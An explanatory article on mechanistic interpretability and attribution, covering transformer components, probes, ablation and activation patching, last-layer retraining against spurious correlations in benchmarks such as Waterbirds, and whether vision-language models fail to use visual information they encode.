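# Attributing behaviour to the parts of a model, in modular architectures and in language models

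## What it means to hold a part of a model responsible for a behaviour

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called its parameters. A large language model has billions of them. A training procedure adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs match a set of examples well enough. People design the procedure and the layout of the network, but nobody decides what a particular parameter will do.

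Attributing a behaviour to a part of such a network means saying which part the behaviour depends on. For example, a researcher might want to know which part of a model supplies the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome, or which part is at fault when the model gets the fact wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "mechanistic interpretability" for the field that studies a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour.

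Attribution looks easy in models built from separate pieces. For example, one network may turn a picture into a list of numbers and a second may turn the list into a label, and an experimenter can replace either network. In a language model, training shapes all the parts together, and they pass information through one shared channel. Even defining the parts therefore takes some care, as does defining what it would mean for one of them to be responsible for a behaviour.

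### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Given some text, a transformer scores every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). For example, the best next token after "The Colosseum is in" is "Rome".

The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. This look-up, called the embedding, gives the starting value of the residual stream, which consists of one running vector for each position in the text. Every later part of the model adds something to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. The vectors contain a few hundred numbers in small models and can contain tens of thousands in large ones.

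A transformer then applies a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains, a head reads from the residual streams at the current and earlier positions, gives each position a weight, and writes a weighted mixture of what it has read to the stream at the current position. A head at the word "in" might put most of its weight on "Colosseum" and copy information about that landmark. One set of parameters determines the weights, and a separate set determines what the head copies.

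The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats each neuron as a pair of weight vectors. The model compares the first vector with the residual stream. The better the match, the more of the second vector the neuron adds to the stream. For example, a neuron that responds to "Colosseum, location wanted" could add a vector that favours "Rome". After the last layer, the unembedding maps the stream at the last position to a score for every token in the vocabulary.

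Barez and colleagues write the whole arrangement as a sum. Leaving aside some rescaling between layers, the stream after layer L is

h_L = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L)

where h_0 is the embedding, Attn_k is the combined output of the heads in layer k, and MLP_k is the output of its feed-forward neurons. The sum invites attribution, because one can pass any single term through the unembedding and see how much it adds to the score for "Rome". Elhage and colleagues work through the smallest case, a transformer with no layers at all. Such a model can only predict the next token from the present one, as with "Obama" after "Barack", and the same direct path from embedding to unembedding survives inside every larger transformer.

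The terms are not independent, however. Each block computes its output from the stream, which includes everything earlier blocks have added, so removing one early term also changes many later ones. The sum is exact for a single run of the model, but it does not show what the model would do without a given part.

### Components and modules

Here, a component is any part of a network that an experimenter can single out and intervene on, such as a neuron, an attention head, or a whole layer. It can also be a direction in activation space, which is a fixed pattern across many of the numbers in a vector. Directions matter because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts.

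A module is a component, or a set of components, that supports one function and could be removed or replaced with little effect on other functions. Calling part of a network a module, rather than just a component, is a claim about how the network works, and that claim can be wrong.

*The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), by the social scientist Herbert Simon, gives the classic account of what makes a system divisible in this way. Simon imagines a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have about the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a lot. After a few days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

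Simon describes this with a table of coefficients r_ij, the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference between them. If one lists the cubicles room by room, all the large coefficients fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every coefficient outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. He calls such a system nearly decomposable. Over short periods each room behaves almost independently of the others. Over long periods a room depends on the others only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building. The smaller ε must be, the fewer systems qualify. Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were a vanishing fraction of all conceivable systems but common in nature. He also allowed that people may find this structure everywhere partly because they fail to understand systems without it, a caution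 that also applies to the search for modules in neural networks.

Whether a transformer is nearly decomposable depends on how strongly its trained parts interact, which the architecture diagram doesn't show. Every block can read what every earlier block wrote, so in principle everything connects to everything. Simon found a similar case in the economy, where consumption has strong links to most other sectors, and he had to qualify his account to accommodate it. Elhage and colleagues show that multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one gives a measure of how far the later layer picks up what the earlier one wrote. This measure is roughly the counterpart of Simon's r_ij.

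A single attention head works with a small subspace of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily write to separate subspaces and never interact. But a feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the preceding neurons outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one, so they cannot all write to separate subspaces.

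Even strong separation in the wiring does not guarantee separate functions. Béna and Goodman tested this in very small networks in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025). They joined two blocks of 25 neurons each and showed each block its own handwritten digit. The task required a block to recognise its digit, but the right answer also depended on whether the two digits were both odd or both even, so the blocks needed to share about one bit of information. Béna and Goodman varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the blocks that they left in place. A standard index of structural modularity, Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)), reaches its maximum of 0.5 when p = 0.

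The blocks still specialised only weakly when Q was above 0.4, which means that fewer than about one in nine of the possible connections between the blocks were present. Specialisation rose sharply only when Q was near its maximum, and three measures of specialisation agreed on this. It was stronger when the two blocks received different kinds of input. When both blocks saw both digits, specialisation depended mainly on block size, and appeared once a block was too small to handle the two digits alone. These are toy networks, so their numbers should not be applied to language models. But they show that a separate part of an architecture may not do a separate job, even when the task divides neatly in two.

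It also helps to think of modularity as a matter of degree. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) uses the term "functional specialisation" when a function consistently draws on only part of a system, and "modular" only when that specialisation is very pronounced.

### Four claims in one sentence

"Component C is responsible for behaviour B" can mean at least four things:

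1. C carries the information that B requires.
2. Changing C changes B. If B fails without C, then C is necessary for B.
3. C alone is enough for B. If B survives when everything else is out of action, then C is sufficient for B.
4. C serves B and little else, so that C is specific to B.

People often confuse these, and a made-up circuit from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) helps distinguish them. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the score for "Prize". Nothing else in the model affects this completion. We can then add an idle head that also copies "Nobel" forward but writes it to a direction that no later part reads.

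Deleting the idle head changes nothing, even though it carries the relevant information. Deleting the copying head makes "Prize" disappear, but that head is not enough by itself, because without the neuron nothing raises the score. The copying head and the neuron are enough together, since the model still answers "Prize" if we switch off every other head and neuron but keep the embedding and unembedding. The pair may also contribute to many other behaviours. If the head copies whatever the previous word is, other neurons may rely on it to complete "Statue of" with "Liberty", and removing the pair would disrupt that completion too.

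These claims cannot be ranked so that each one implies those below it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with logic gates. If an output needs both A and B, each is necessary but neither is sufficient. If either A or B is enough, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, so an experimenter who removes only A sees no effect and may wrongly conclude that A plays no role. Both patterns can occur in real transformers, for instance when one head depends on an earlier one or when two heads perform the same function in parallel.

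Redundancy also means that a set of parts found to produce a behaviour may not be the only one that does. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists this confusion of existence with uniqueness as one way interpretability findings go beyond their evidence.

All four claims hold, at best, for the tested inputs. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) separates claims about attention heads in a similar way and adds a stricter test. The test moves a head's activation into a prompt that asks for a different computation and checks whether the activation still has the effect that the head's supposed role implies.

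### Probes, ablation and activation patching

Three experimental methods recur throughout this literature, and they test different claims.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations carry that information. This result bears only on claim 1, because information can be present in the activations without affecting the model's behaviour, as Kendiukhov (2025) notes in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*.

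Ablating a component C removes its contribution by setting its activation to zero, to an average, or to the value it takes on another input. If the behaviour suffers, changing the component changes the behaviour, which is claim 2. Ablation can also test the other causal claims. Ablating everything except C tests whether C is sufficient, and measuring unrelated abilities after ablating C tests whether C is specific. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) tests specificity by comparing the impairment an ablation is meant to cause with the collateral damage. Ablation results can mislead, partly because other components may compensate for the missing one.

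Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another and measures how the output changes. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one of the saved activations pasted in. If the scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component's activation affects which city the model names, which is again claim 2.

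The choice of the two inputs determines which parts such an experiment can find. Swapping the landmark finds parts that process landmarks and the facts about them. Swapping the English sentence for its Italian equivalent, "Il Colosseo è dentro", finds parts that track the language. Zeroing an activation doesn't allow this control, because it removes all the information the activation carried.

The direction of a patch also affects what it tests. Pasting an activation from an altered input into a normal run tests whether the original activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour, while pasting a normal activation into an altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. This is a weaker sense of "sufficient" than in claim 3. In the Nobel example, restoring the neuron's activation alone brings back "Prize" because that activation already reflects the work of the copying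 head. If everything except the neuron were ablated, the neuron would have nothing to respond to.

No single result of this kind is strong evidence that a part is responsible for a behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for a pattern of results in which patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples.

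### What attribution is for

Zhang and colleagues organise their survey around practical uses and treat locating a component as the diagnosis that comes before any intervention. The use determines which of the four claims one needs.

Diagnosing a fault, such as a model repeatedly giving a wrong date, requires knowing which components change the answer. Monitoring activations for warning signs requires less, because a monitor can rely on information that the model never uses, as long as that information reliably accompanies the behaviour.

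Repair requires more, because someone who edits a component to correct one fact wants to leave the other facts unchanged. The component must therefore affect the behaviour and also be fairly specific to it. Barez and colleagues caution that even identifying and validating a mechanism does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour.

Removing an ability from a model altogether, such as the ability to give instructions for making a weapon, is harder still. Showing that one circuit is sufficient for the ability does not help much if a second circuit is also sufficient, because the ability will survive the loss of the first. A developer needs evidence that the remaining parts cannot produce the ability, and that users do not depend on anything else the removed parts did.

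## Separating the feature extractor from the predictor

The simplest case for attribution is a model with two parts in sequence, such as the two-network image classifier described earlier. Its first part is the feature extractor, its second part is the predictor or head, and the vector that passes between them is the representation. Vision-language models, which pass an image encoder's output to a language model, have a similar layout. With h for the extractor and g for the predictor, the model is

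f(x) = g(h(x))

In a typical image classifier, h comprises every layer except the last. The last layer, g, scores each class with a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation h(x). Because g receives information about the picture only through h(x), an experimenter can use this split to locate the failure when f keeps getting one kind of input wrong.

1. Freeze h, so that its parameters no longer change, and discard g.
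2. Train a new predictor g′ on the vectors h(x), using examples on which the old model's mistake would be costly.
3. Test g′(h(x)) on fresh inputs of the kind that f got wrong.
4. If the failure has disappeared, the information needed for the right answer was already in h(x), because g′ had no other source of information about x.

A positive result supports the first of the four claims above, that the extractor carries the information the behaviour requires. It also shows that changing the predictor is enough to change the behaviour. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the extractor may have lost the information, it may hold the information in a form that g′ cannot use, or there may be too few new examples.

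### Classifiers that rely on backgrounds

The best-known use of this argument concerns spurious correlations, which are patterns that occur with the right label in the training data but have nothing to do with why it is right. For example, networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals place in the image. Much early work attributed such failures to poor representations and concluded that the whole network needed a different kind of training.

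Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) challenged that view in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Their main test case was Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto landscapes. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. The two matching combinations have 3,498 and 1,057 training images, while the two mismatched ones have 184 and 56. Average accuracy hides failures on such rare combinations, so researchers in this area report worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and false cue.

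Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained to classify photographs from the large ImageNet collection, and trained it further on Waterbirds by minimising the average error. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%. On birds against a plain grey background, the same network reached 93.7%, almost as good as the 94.7% of a network trained on images in which bird and background were unrelated. A network that had seen no mismatched images in training scored 38.4% on ordinary backgrounds and 94% on grey ones. These networks could tell the birds apart, but a misleading background affected their predictions more than the bird did.

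Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced the last layer. They used validation data, which the network had not trained on, and drew a subset with equal numbers from all four groups, so that the background no longer predicted the bird. They fitted a new last layer to this subset by logistic regression, which finds the weighted sum of features that best predicts a label. A penalty on the weights pushed those of irrelevant features toward zero. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

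They applied the same procedure to three other benchmarks. Two of these are text tasks, for which the extractor was BERT, an early transformer.

| Dataset | Task | False cue | Worst-group accuracy, before → after | Average accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
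| MultiNLI | Whether a second sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral to a first | Negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

Average accuracy fell because it weights the groups by their share of the training data, where the false cue usually helps. The gains were also smaller on the text tasks, and with worst-group accuracy at 70% or 75%, many errors remained even with a new last layer.

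The experiment can also suggest that the fault lies in the extractor. Kirichenko and colleagues built images from two halves, with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top as the false cue and a harder object below as the true one. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks relied entirely on the digit and scored 0% on mismatched images. A new last layer still recovered high accuracy if the lower half was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or a truck. When the halves agreed in only 99% of the training images, a new last layer came close to the best achievable accuracy even with the cars and trucks.

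Image networks tend to classify by texture where people classify by shape. On pictures whose shape and texture suggested different classes, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining only its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%. The last layer therefore accounts for only part of the preference for texture.

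### Robust training and the last layer

If the extractor already carries the true cue, what do specialised training methods improve? The leading method at the time was group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss and requires a group label for every training example. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained some networks with group DRO and others with ordinary training, then gave both sets the same kind of new last layer.

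On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and group DRO reached 90.6%. After last-layer retraining, they reached 91.1% and 90.0%, so group DRO's advantage disappeared. Across six image and text datasets, no robust method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once both had retrained last layers. Retraining did not improve the best group DRO models, except on a satellite-image dataset whose validation and test images are newer than its training images. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that group DRO mostly finds better weights for the last layer and does little to improve the features.

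Regularisation also affected the feature extractor and the complete model differently. On CelebA, the network trained without weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, had the lowest worst-group accuracy of the networks compared before last-layer retraining and the highest after it. Judging the extractors by the worst-group accuracy of the complete models would have ranked this one last.

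### What the new head learns from

A retrained head has different parameters from the old one and was also trained on different data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tried to separate the effects of these two differences. Earlier work had reported a puzzling "free lunch": last-layer retraining helped even when the new examples were as unbalanced as the original training set.

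Hill and colleagues first suspected neural collapse, in which the representations of all training examples in a class bunch together around their average, but they did not find it on any of four benchmarks during a normal training run, or even after more than three times the usual number of steps. They had reasoned that the majority group would dominate that average and bias the old head, while examples the extractor had not seen would remain spread out, so a new head trained on them would be less biased.

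They then varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups' size, separately for the original training set and the retraining set. They trained all layers of the comparison model on both sets combined, so both approaches used the same amount of data. Retraining gave significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. Earlier reports of gains without explicit balancing had come from procedures that improved the balance indirectly, for instance by giving extra weight to examples the first model got wrong.

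This result clarifies step 2 of the argument by showing that refitting the head is not enough on its own. An experimenter who retrains the head on data with the old imbalance may see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the extractor lacks the true cue. The result also gives some independent support to the claim about extractors, because unbalanced data apparently did the extractor little harm. A head retrained at a given balance performed much like a whole network trained at that balance, with a correlation above 0.9 between the two on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

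### A repair does not identify one part at fault

It does not follow that the head was at fault, as a small example shows. Let c be the true cue and s the false one. Each is +1 or −1, the right answer is always c, and the two cues agree on 95% of cases. The extractor outputs the pair (c, s), and the head computes c + 3s and answers with its sign.

When the cues agree, the score is +4 or −4 and the answer is right. When they disagree, the score is −2 (c = +1, s = −1) or +2 (c = −1, s = +1) and the answer is wrong. The model is therefore right on 95% of cases overall.

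Retraining the head to use c alone gives the weights 1 and 0 and repairs every case. An engineer could also keep the old head and delete s from the extractor, so that it outputs (c, 0). The score is then c + 3 × 0 = c, which is also always right. Shrinking s to a quarter of its size before it reaches the head also works, because the score becomes c + 0.75s, which always has the sign of c.

The failure occurs only if the extractor passes on s and the head gives s more weight than c, so removing either condition is enough to stop it. The retraining experiment rules out an extractor that outputs only s, because no new head could have helped in that case. But it doesn't establish whether the real fault is the presence of s or the weight on s. That depends on other considerations, such as whether a second head uses the same extractor to classify landscapes and so needs s.

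The additive score is a reasonable approximation of a real classifier's score. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the class scores for a Waterbirds image are close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

The third repair also has a real counterpart. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, changed only the scale of the representation. Training a linear head usually involves a penalty on large weights. If one rescales all the independent directions of the representation to have equal variance, and writes v_j for the head's weight on direction j in these new units, the penalty on the original weights becomes

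τ × (v_1²/λ_1 + v_2²/λ_2 + …)

where λ_j is the variance of direction j before rescaling and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Using a direction with a large variance is cheap. If the false cue varies on five times the scale of the true one, its variance is 25 times as large, and the head pays one twenty-fifth of the penalty for relying on it equally. The head can then classify most examples by the false cue and fit the few exceptions with irrelevant features, of which a large representation has plenty.

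Whitening rescales the representation so that all the variances are equal, which removes this preference. Holstege and colleagues trained one head on the original representations and one on the whitened ones, using the same examples. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points without adding information to the representation or changing the group balance. It also produced a significant gain on CelebA but none on MultiNLI, perhaps because negation words are not a high-variance feature there. The cue a new head uses therefore depends on more than group balance, which Hill and colleagues identified as the main reason last-layer retraining works. The two findings are compatible, because Hill and colleagues applied no explicit penalty to the last layer and did not vary the scale of the features.

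### Whether the interface stays fixed

The argument assumes that the numbers passing from the extractor h to the head g keep the same meaning throughout the experiment. Freezing h guarantees this when the experimenter replaces g, but the guarantee doesn't hold when the experimenter replaces h and keeps g.

The numbers in a representation have no meaning apart from the head that uses them. If one multiplies every representation by an invertible matrix R and has the head apply the inverse of R first, the model computes the same function. Two extractors can therefore carry identical information in incompatible formats. In the two-cue example, suppose a second extractor outputs (c, −s) instead of (c, s). With the old head, the score becomes c − 3s, and accuracy falls from 95% to 5%. If the second extractor outputs (s, c) instead, the score becomes s + 3c, and accuracy rises to 100%. All of these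 extractors carry the same information about the input, so neither change in accuracy reflects a difference in their quality.

Extractors usually have to be trained to be interchangeable. *Towards Reusable Network Components by Learning Compatible Representations* (2020) describes training three image extractors of different designs jointly with a single shared head. An extra layer gives all three the same output format. To add new classes, the developer freezes one extractor, updates the shared head using that extractor, and attaches the updated head to the other two. A concept bottleneck model fixes the interface differently, by requiring the extractor to output named concepts such as wing colour.

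In networks without such provisions, an experimenter can easily test whether a new head repairs the failure, but can rarely test whether a new extractor would repair it with the old head. Research that relies on the first test will therefore tend to find faults in the head.

### Whether the new head reads the answer or learns the task

A new predictor might succeed because it has learned to extract the features itself. In the extreme case, the extractor does nothing, so h(x) = x. A large enough network in place of g′, with enough data, could then solve the whole task, and we would still conclude in step 4 that the information was in h(x). This would be true but uninteresting, since the picture already contained that information.

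Restricting g′ to a single linear layer and a small dataset makes the conclusion more informative, because the layer can only weigh features that the extractor has already computed. But it can still combine general-purpose features into an ability that the original model never had. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by fitting a new last layer to a ResNet-50 that had been trained on ImageNet but not on Waterbirds. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%, and training the extractor on Waterbirds first raised this only to 92.9%. With a larger network and more pretraining images, including many of the same bird species, accuracy was 94% without training the extractor on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it.

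The conclusion that h carried the needed information still holds after this control, but most of the relevant features were there before training on Waterbirds began. The Waterbirds result therefore doesn't show that a network learns to recognise birds even while its training rewards attention to backgrounds, and Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a main measure of feature learning. Other datasets offer better evidence of feature learning. On CelebA, satellite images and chest X-rays, training the extractor on the task improved the result for every network they tried. The experiments with two-part images also succeeded without any pretraining.

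On the satellite images, retraining the head improved even the group DRO model, which Izmailov and colleagues attribute to the new head adapting to more recent images. A gain from such adaptation doesn't show whether the old head ignored a true cue.

### Whether the extractor depends on its head

Ordinary training updates both the extractor and the head at every step, so training with a better head might have produced a different extractor, although blaming the head suggests that the extractor would have been the same. According to *Breaking Inter-Layer Co-Adaptation by Classifier Anonymization* (2019), each update makes the classifier better at separating the features it currently receives, however complex their arrangement, and adjusts the extractor to suit the current classifier. This co-adaptation may make the features needlessly complicated. The paper proposes a way to train an extractor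 without fitting it to one particular classifier.

The dependence can also slow the learning of the true cue. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, analyse a network that has already learned to predict the label from a simpler false cue. Let λ be the fraction of examples on which the cues agree. The best prediction from s alone gives the right label a probability of λ when the cues agree and 1 − λ when they disagree. The size of the training signal on each example is one minus that probability, so its average is

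λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ)

Without a useful false cue, the network would start from a probability of one half on every example, and the signal would be 1/2. The false cue therefore multiplies the signal for learning the true cue c by 4λ(1 − λ), which is 0.19, or about a fifth, at λ = 0.95. In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, networks with unlimited data eventually learned the true cue perfectly, even at λ = 0.99. With limited data, the delay led to worse performance.

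On the standard benchmarks, the extractor seems to depend little on how the head is trained. Group DRO changes the signal that reaches the extractor throughout training, but Izmailov and colleagues found that it produced no better features than ordinary training. However, it matters that the true cues in those benchmarks are very reliable.

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, studied what happens when the true cue is noisy, for instance because people have mislabelled some of the examples. In their theory, the label equals the true cue plus random noise of standard deviation η_core, and the false cue equals the label plus noise of standard deviation η_spu. Both cues give imperfect evidence about the label, so a model predicts best by combining them. This explains why training learns the true cue at all when an easier one is available. The best combination gives the true cue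 a share of

α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

α is 4/5 if the false cue has twice the noise of the true one, and 1/5 in the reverse case.

The consequences are clearest when the extractor outputs a single number, αc + (1 − α)s, which a new head can only rescale. If α = 4/5, restoring c to full strength means multiplying the output by 1.25, which gives c + 0.25s. If α = 1/5, it means multiplying by 5, which gives c + 4s, and this is mostly noise once s no longer predicts the label.

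Ye and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer linear networks with unlimited data. When the true cue is less noisy than the false one, a network that is trained for long enough and then given a new last layer has an error at most 1 + η_core²/η_spu² times the best possible error. When the true cue is noisier, they prove a lower bound on the error that rises far above the best possible error as the false cue becomes less noisy relative to the true one.

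To test the theory, they flipped labels in image datasets and compared new last layers fitted to the extractor before and after it was trained on the task. On images made of two halves, training the extractor improved the result by up to 6.7 points when the true cue was the cleaner one and worsened it by as much as 12 points when it was the noisier one. On Waterbirds, where 5% of birds appear on the wrong background, training the extractor raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points with clean labels, but lowered it when 6% of labels were wrong, and by 5.5 points when 10% were. The trend was weaker on CelebA, where the gain shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5.

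In the harmful cases, the pretrained extractor represented the true cue in a usable form, but training on the task degraded that representation. The paper is named after its remedy, which selects some of the original features without using the labels, freezes them, and trains the rest as usual. On Waterbirds with 10% label noise, this raised worst-group accuracy after retraining from 87.6% to 92.4%. The extractor was partly at fault in these cases, and a better head could not fully correct the problem.

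Even when an extractor learns both cues, a new head can discard the false one only if the two are separate enough in the representation. Qiu and colleagues looked for this separation in small networks whose inputs were strings of +1s and −1s. The true cue was a function of one set of positions, and the false cue was a simpler function of another set. The neurons divided into two groups, one that learned the false cue early and kept responding to it, and one that gradually learned the true cue. Retraining the last layer sharply reduced the weight on the false-cue group relative to the true-cue group. When the cues agreed often enough, the false-cue group persisted even after the network learned the true cue, so the false cue remained available to any later head.

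Qiu and colleagues fitted two last layers for image networks, one to predict the true cue and one to predict the false cue, and found that very few neurons had large weights in both. This is close to the two-cue example, in which c and s arrive as separate numbers. But the artificial inputs were built with the cues in separate positions, and Qiu and colleagues assume in their theory that the two groups of neurons stay separate, which they expect would be hard to prove. It is still an open question whether networks separate cues as cleanly when the cues overlap in the input.

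## Information that a model encodes but does not use

Vision-language models answer questions about images, and they have the kind of boundary that last-layer retraining relies on. In the most common design, an image encoder divides the image into patches and computes a vector for each patch. A projection layer converts these vectors into visual tokens, which have the same format as token embeddings. The language model then processes the visual tokens, followed by the tokens of the question, so it receives information about the image only through the visual tokens.

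Suppose such a model is shown a red traffic light and answers "green". Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, distinguish two possible sources of the error. In a representation failure, the model's representation of the image lacks the evidence for "red". In a utilisation failure, the representation contains that evidence, but the model doesn't use it successfully. A better encoder could fix the first, while the second calls for changes in how the language model finds and uses the information it receives.

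Earlier work had found cases of utilisation failure. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models on six tasks that depend on visual detail, such as finding the point in one image that corresponds to a point in another. The models often performed near chance, although probes could read the visual representations at every layer about as well as those of the vision encoder alone. Fu and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was the language model's ability to interpret those representations. Their result does not show what share of a model's errors such failures explain.

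### Reading an object's colour from the visual tokens

Veikherman and colleagues tried to estimate that share. They asked two small open models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs. Each question listed 11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes as possible answers. The dataset's annotations gave each object's location and true attributes.

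Their probe is called VELens. For a yellow car, it works as follows:

1. At each layer of the language model, take the visual tokens for the patches that show the car.
2. Pass each one through the unembedding, as if it were the model's final output, and rank the words in the vocabulary by score. This technique is known as the logit lens.
3. Compute the fraction of the other colour words that rank below "yellow". If "yellow" beats eight of the ten others, the score is 0.8.
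4. Average the scores over the patches, which gives one number per layer.
5. Give these numbers to a logistic regression, trained to separate attributes that the annotators marked as present from those they marked as absent.

The probe gets the car's location from the annotations, but the model has to find the car itself. Veikherman and colleagues therefore added a second probe for whether the model had located the object. The best version measured how much of the attention from the object's name in the question went to patches inside the object's region. They counted the evidence as encoded only if both probes found it. The best combination had an ROC-AUC of 0.95 on LLaVA and 0.91 on Qwen (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation).

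The probes found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, and these are the estimated shares of utilisation failures.

The split does not exactly match the boundary between the encoder and the language model. The visual tokens come before the question and cannot attend to later tokens, so they depend only on the image. But VELens reads them after some of the language model's layers have processed them, and the language model may improve on what it receives. Takishita, Gala and colleagues studied this kind of compensation in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* by ablating attention in three models. A low rate of representation failures therefore does not show that the encoder alone represented the image well.

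### Allowing for an imperfect probe

VELens can miss evidence that is present and report evidence that is absent, so Veikherman and colleagues also derived bounds. Let μ be the true share of errors that are utilisation failures, and let n be the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence. Let m be the probability that the probe finds nothing when the evidence is present, and a the probability that it finds nothing when the evidence is absent. Then

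n = μm + (1 − μ)a ≥ (1 − μ)a

and therefore

μ ≥ 1 − n/a

Nobody can measure *a* directly, because nobody knows which errors lack the evidence. Veikherman and colleagues instead added noise to the object, keeping it recognisable, and measured how often the probe then found nothing. They assume that *a* is at least as large as this rate, so the rate is safe to use in place of *a*.

For example, suppose the probe finds no evidence in 20 of 100 errors, and in 50 of the same 100 after the noise is added. By assumption, the probe finds nothing in at least half of the errors that truly lack evidence. At most 40 errors can then lack evidence, because half of any larger number would exceed 20. At least 60 of the 100 are therefore utilisation failures.

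Blurring the background of the images to make the object stand out gives an upper bound in the same way. If the probe finds evidence in 80 of the original images and 90 of the blurred ones, μ is at most 80/90, or 89%.

On the real data, the lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The upper bound was less informative because blurring the background barely changed the probe's results.

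The lower bound depends heavily on the assumption about a, which could fail if the probe partly relies on what the object is. The probe might find "red" in patches of a fire engine because fire engines are usually red, even if the actual colour has been lost. Noise hides the fire engine as well as its colour, so the probe could more often find no colour in noisy images than in clear images that lack the colour. If a were 0.25 in the example above, the 20 cases could account for 80 errors, and the lower bound would fall from 60% to 20%. Veikherman and colleagues give an intuitive argument for the assumption, which cannot be checked directly.

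They also tested the diagnosis by multiplying the attention weights from every text token to the object's patches by about 7.4 before renormalising. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others, but made 4.7% of the previously correct answers wrong. The higher correction rate for errors with detected evidence supports the diagnosis, although about three quarters of those errors remained.

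### Images that change without changing the answer

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, approached the problem by altering the image and measuring whether the output responded. For each question, software located the relevant part of the picture and blurred it. If p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities of next token t with the original and the blurred image, the Visual Sensitivity Index is

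VSI = Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t))

The index is zero if the blur changes nothing. Across six models and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of the samples scored below 0.05.

Zhang then tested whether the image encoders had encoded the blur. Zhang kept the 83 of 200 samples that scored below 0.05 for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Linear probes on the six models' own encoders distinguished the blurred images from the clean ones with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.79. The models' top-scoring token changed on only 2% to 11% of the same samples. Zhang subtracted this rate from the probe accuracy and reported a gap of 0.66 to 0.71.

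But an encoder could detect blur without representing the spoon that the question is about, because blurring removes sharp edges whatever the picture shows. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a utilisation failure from a representation failure.

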